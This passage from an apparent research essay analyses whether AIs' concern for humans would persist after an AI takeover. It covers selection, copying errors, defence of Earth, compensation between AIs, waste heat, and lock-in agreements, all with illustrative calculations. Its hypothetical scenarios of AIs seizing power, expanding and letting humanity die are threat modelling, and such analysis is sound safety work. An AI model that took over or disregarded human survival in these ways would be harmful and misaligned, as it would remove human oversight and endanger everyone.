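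AIs differ from organisms most in how accurately they can be copied. When a trait only slightly reduces an organism's reproduction, mutation usually destroys it long before selection would. AIs can check copies of themselves with a checksum, a short code computed from a file. A standard 256-bit checksum would miss a random error only about once in 10⁷⁷ corrupted copies. If AIs changed only through copying errors, a faint concern for humans should last far longer than the unused abilities of Lenski's bacteria. But retraining changes a large part of a network at once, so an AI that retrained its successors without checking what they cared about would be more like the strains that had lost their DNA repair.

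Design also removes a protection that traits have in nature when they burden an organism only slightly. A bacterium can't get rid of a useless gene until a mutation breaks it, and then the mutant has to spread. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* found that 22 to 31 per cent of the protein *E. coli* makes on glucose comes from genes with no detectable benefit there. An engineer who wanted bacteria only for growing on glucose could try to remove all of those genes in one revision. An AI could drop some of its own goals just as quickly, but it could also build goals permanently into every successor, which no bacterium can do with its genes.

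Energy may also be the wrong thing to count, because growth can be limited by other resources. Silicon, for example, can limit the growth of diatoms, single-celled algae with glassy shells, but is irrelevant to most other organisms. *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size in phytoplankton* measures the burden of a gene as a share of the cell's nitrogen and phosphorus, and compares the results with Lynch and Marinov's energy figures. If AIs were short of rock near the Sun rather than sunlight, the figures in the table would be far too low.

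While humans decide which AIs get copied, AIs are like dogs whose breeders decide which ones have puppies. The comparison with wild organisms applies only once humans no longer make that decision. If developers had trained AIs to be considerate to people, a takeover would be like a river fish's arrival in a cave, because a trait that had been useful would become useless. The cavefish suggest that whether the concern survived would depend partly on what else it was connected to. A separate rule about humans would be as vulnerable as a gene that affects only colour. A concern that relied on the same mechanisms as something the AIs still needed, such as the ability to keep agreements with one another, would be harder to lose by accident, and removing it on purpose could do more damage than the sunlight was worth.

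## Whether humans survive when only some AIs care

The share of AIs that care about humans is a poor guide to whether people on Earth would survive, even though biologists judge how well a trait is doing by how many organisms still have it. If 99 per cent of AIs kept a residual concern for humans, one of the others could still kill everyone by taking the planet apart. The concern might even last longer after that, because an AI gives up nothing by caring about people who no longer exist.

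Humans could also survive after every AI had lost its concern for them, for example under a treaty that no AI had enough reason to break. Greenblatt mentions AIs that don't want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change. They might leave Earth alone even if they didn't care about humans, though he thinks their other activities could still kill people as a side effect.

The LessWrong essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AIs will keep humanity alive on a tiny share of the universe's resources. A comment under it suggests that a very stingy AI could instead let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. The AI would have acted on its concern for humanity without benefiting anyone alive today.

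### One destroyer or one protector

How many AIs have to care about humans depends on what a single AI can do. I made up the numbers in the two examples here. Suppose any one of 1,000 AIs could ruin Earth, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of not caring about humans. The chance that all of them care is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. Suppose instead that Earth belongs to one AI that cares about humans and can defend the planet with few resources. Humans would then survive even if the other 999 AIs were indifferent to them.

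| Independent AIs | Chance that all care, if each is 99% likely to | Chance that at least one cares, if each is 1% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

If each AI has a 1 per cent chance of caring about humans, then among 1,000 AIs at least one almost certainly cares. But humans survive only if an AI that cares controls Earth. If Earth went to an AI at random, humans would have a 1 per cent chance of surviving, however many AIs there were.

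The AIs' goals might not be independent. If all 1,000 were copies of one model with the same goals, the chance that all cared would be 99 per cent. If they came from ten separate designs, it would be about 90 per cent.

The danger from a single destroyer also grows with time. In the earlier example, where one copy in a million lost the concern, an indifferent type took about a million generations to begin taking over. But the first indifferent AI appears after about 1,000 generations in a population of 1,000, and after about one generation in a population of a million. Slow selection therefore doesn't protect humans if one indifferent AI can destroy Earth. A sole protector would be safer from copying errors, but it would have no replacement. If each redesign had a 1 per cent chance of removing its concern, the protector would probably have lost it after 69 redesigns.

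Greenblatt's default expectation is closer to the case with many possible destroyers. If several AIs have some power and some of them want a fast industrial expansion, he expects it to happen unless the others coordinate to prevent it or fight the AIs responsible. Arnold similarly claims that one grabby lineage is enough. Both arguments leave open whether AIs that care could stop the rest.

### Defending Earth

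William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) discusses defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found new methods. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make the advantage permanent, especially between star systems. But Earth's most likely attackers would be a few light-minutes away, much closer than another star system.

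The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who thought defence probably has the advantage in space was considering attackers who want to take resources, not weapons that only destroy. The same commenter gave a roughly 40 per cent chance that something like vacuum decay is feasible. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of space itself that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Much simpler weapons could kill everyone on Earth. Sandberg's deterrent, in which an owner under attack destroys its own resources, is also useless to an AI whose purpose is to keep people alive.

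People are easy to kill in ways that AIs are not. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* gives the crude example of an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. A state that invents a weapon can usually expect its rivals to copy it and use it against the inventor. Copying this weapon wouldn't threaten an AI that doesn't breathe, while humans would need sealed habitats for the whole species.

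A protector also has to be ready in time. In simplified terms, *The Polarity Problem* models contests between AIs in which the defender is safe if its lag behind the attacker, plus the time it needs to develop a defence, is less than the time the attacker needs to develop an attack. If an attack takes twelve months to develop and a defence takes nine, the defender is safe if it is less than three months behind. Pausing for one month to spare Earth would use up a third of that margin. The paper suggests that humans are probably safer with several superintelligences than with one, because they are less likely to lose power. If they do lose it, though, each additional AI is another that might destroy them.

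An AI that owned only Earth would soon have too few resources to defend it. *How to Make the Future Better*, a companion essay to MacAskill's, points out that whoever seized the solar system's unowned resources could gain a billion times the energy that Earth receives from the Sun, and could dominate everyone else without fighting. An AI with only Earth's energy could hold out against such a rival only if defence took about a billionth of the energy that attack did. An AI protecting humans would therefore need a large share of the solar system too.

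Even a powerful AI that cares about humans might use only a small share of its resources to protect Earth. As a rough calculation, suppose a caring AI and an indifferent one each control half of the Sun's output. If the caring AI would commit at most a billionth of its power to protecting humans, it could use up to 1.9 × 10¹⁷ watts, nearly 10,000 times humanity's present power use. The indifferent AI could commit far more to taking Earth, but it would gain only about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so it would have no reason to use more than that. A modest advantage for the defender could then be enough to protect humans. Early on, when Earth has most of the factories, an attacker would have much more to gain.

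### Property and payment

An AI protecting humans would have more reason to defend Earth if the planet were part of a larger territory. An AI that lets a rival take one planet can expect to lose others, so it would guard its borders even if it didn't care about the humans inside them.

Arnold expects that even something like property rights, with Earth as a protected zone, would fail. One of his examples is the United States, which kept taking land from Native Americans and gave some back, mostly poor land, once its control was secure. His historical examples are simplified, as he admits, and they involve owners too weak to enforce their claims. Humans who owned Earth would be in the same position, but an AI owner could enforce its claim, and rivals that ignored it would weaken the rule that protected their own property. Humans might therefore be safer living on an AI's property than owning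 the planet themselves. Carlsmith draws a related distinction with the example of children who don't have to be able to fight because their parents hire a guard.

If nobody owned Earth, the AIs that cared could compensate the others for sparing it. Suppose every AI with industry on Earth has to pause for a month. Together they would lose 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe, and the indifferent ones demand full compensation. An AI that expects to own a thousandth of the reachable universe and would give up a billionth of its share can offer 10⁻¹² of the total. Fifteen such AIs could just cover the loss, so Earth could be spared even if the other 985 out of 1,000 equally wealthy AIs were indifferent.

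This assumes that bargaining goes smoothly. Each caring AI would prefer that the others contribute, and if even one of the 15 held back, they would fall short. Any AI able to ruin Earth could refuse to sign until it got nearly the whole sum. A levy on all 1,000 AIs would avoid these problems if somebody were strong enough to collect it. Because every lineage would lose the same share, selection would not favour the indifferent ones.

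### Heat from industry in space

Owning Earth would not keep out other AIs' waste heat. Greenblatt lists boiling oceans among the ways an industrial expansion could kill everyone, and moving industry into space would not remove that danger. Suppose collectors inside Earth's orbit catch nearly all of the Sun's light but leave a gap so that Earth still gets its full share. Almost all the energy they collect eventually becomes heat. If they radiate it equally in all directions, then by a rough calculation it would about double the energy Earth receives. A warm, wet atmosphere can't radiate that much away, so the oceans would boil.

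The warming would start long before the collectors were complete. Once they caught 0.7 per cent of the Sun's output, their heat would directly warm Earth by about 0.6°C. The AIs could avoid this by pointing the collectors' radiators north and south, away from the plane of the planets' orbits. That might make the collectors harder to build or less efficient, which would be a burden beyond giving up Earth's share of sunlight.

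A single careless AI would do little harm this way. If 1,000 AIs each ran a thousandth of the finished collectors, and ten of them let their heat shine on Earth, the planet would warm by less than 1°C. An agreement about radiators could therefore work even if a few AIs broke it, whereas an agreement about weapons or rapidly growing factories on Earth might fail if even one did.

### Agreements and stable goals

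Selection could continue even if AIs' goals never changed, because lineages that already differed could still grow at different rates. An agreement would stop this if it fixed every lineage's share of resources or made sparing Earth equally burdensome for all of them.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make both stable goals and lasting enforcement feasible. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. According to the paper, an institution with AGI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It could store its goals in many places, so that no local disaster would erase them. Error correction would need little extra hardware, because the amount required to keep a computation's error rate constant grows only with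 the logarithm of the number of steps.

Learning is harder to make safe than copying, because an AI has to learn new things to do its job, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution keep its original AI in storage and start it afresh for each difficult question. It could brief several copies in different ways and have them compare conclusions. AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and a majority vote among AIs with slightly different histories would cancel out random changes. As a last resort, the institution could forbid any reasoning that might alter its values, or halt technological progress altogether. MacAskill compares consulting the stored AI to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. An AI whose concern for humans had faded over many redesigns could likewise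 ask its original about Earth, provided it still wanted to follow the answer.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate such drift, though they are less sure of this than of accurate storage. They claim only that such institutions are feasible. They think people could probably learn to give AIs the intended goals reliably with enough time and effort, though nobody yet knows how. They set aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Misaligned AIs could use the same methods if they knew how to align their own successors.

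The paper's model institution also has uncontested military and economic dominance. To keep it, the institution might have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution, or settling unclaimed parts of space. An agreement that protected only Earth would need much less policing. Suppose an AI could increase its resources by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ by taking Earth's sunlight, and the penalty was a thousandth of everything it owned. It would expect to lose by breaking the agreement if its chance of being penalised was more than about one in two million. People could live under such an agreement even if no AI cared about them. In a close race, where a month's lead might be worth 6 per cent or more, the penalty would have to be far larger.

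AIs might manage this without a dominant institution. MacAskill describes treaties in which two countries verify that all of each other's military and law-enforcement AIs will uphold the terms. To do this, they would need a reliable way to read an AI's goals from its neural network. He thinks both sides might want such a treaty to avoid wasting resources on conflict. Locusts, which value expansion for its own sake, would have no such reason to sign. Carlsmith thinks the others would have to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or stop them from growing powerful. He finds this frightening because it could mean limits on reproduction, technology and space travel. He also isn't sure it is possible, since selection happens at many levels at once and a ruler would have to foresee conflicts within its own system.

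*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) predicts that values will become permanent by default because AIs would protect their goals, much as Omohundro expected. It adds that an AI might still reinterpret its goals while updating itself. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* claims that a minimal concern for humans would persist indefinitely if AIs were competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended drift in all their descendants.

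The same methods would preserve indifference just as well. If the AIs agreed on a permanent division of the stars after most of them had stopped caring about humans, the minority that still cared would keep its share. But humans would still die if the agreement let one of the AIs use Earth.

### How early AIs would have to agree

MacAskill thinks a short period of control can grow into a permanent one. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that an institution need not have all the necessary technology at the start, or know exactly what it wants to preserve. They and MacAskill worry that someone could use this method to make bad values permanent, but AIs could also use it to extend a temporary promise to leave Earth alone.

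Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. Suppose an agreement has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in its first period, and the risk halves in each later period. A separate calculation gives it about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the agreement has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and about one chance in 38,000 of surviving a hundred.

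*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers another reason for optimism. The first AGIs might take the danger of building smarter successors more seriously than humans do, and enforce a pause until they knew how to build them safely. Superintelligence might then arrive decades after it became technically possible. That would delay the redesigns in which AIs are most likely to lose a small concern for humans by mistake. One commenter thought such a pause unlikely, because an AGI need not be as attached to its values as many humans are to theirs, and might prefer those of a smarter successor.

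Arnold is more pessimistic about timing and fears that even a year's delay could be too long. But his argument about speed applies to diplomacy as well as to evolution. AIs that think a thousand times faster than people can also negotiate a thousand times faster. Inspecting factories and weapons would take longer, because inspectors have to travel and build equipment, but a grabby lineage also has to travel and build equipment to seize territory.

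The AIs could settle questions about Earth in stages. If industry starts at humanity's present power use, its heat on the ground would warm the planet by 0.6°C after about six doublings, while heat from collectors in space would take about 37 doublings to do the same. If industry doubled every month, the AIs would have about six months to agree about factories on Earth and about three years to agree about where to point their radiators in space.
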